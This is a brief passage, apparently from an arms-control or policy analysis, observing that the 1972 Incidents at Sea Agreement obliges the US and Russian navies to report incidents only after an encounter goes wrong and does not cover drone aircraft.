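The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement comes closer, because it requires the American and Russian navies to report incidents to each other. But that duty applies only after an encounter has gone wrong, and it does not cover drone aircraft.
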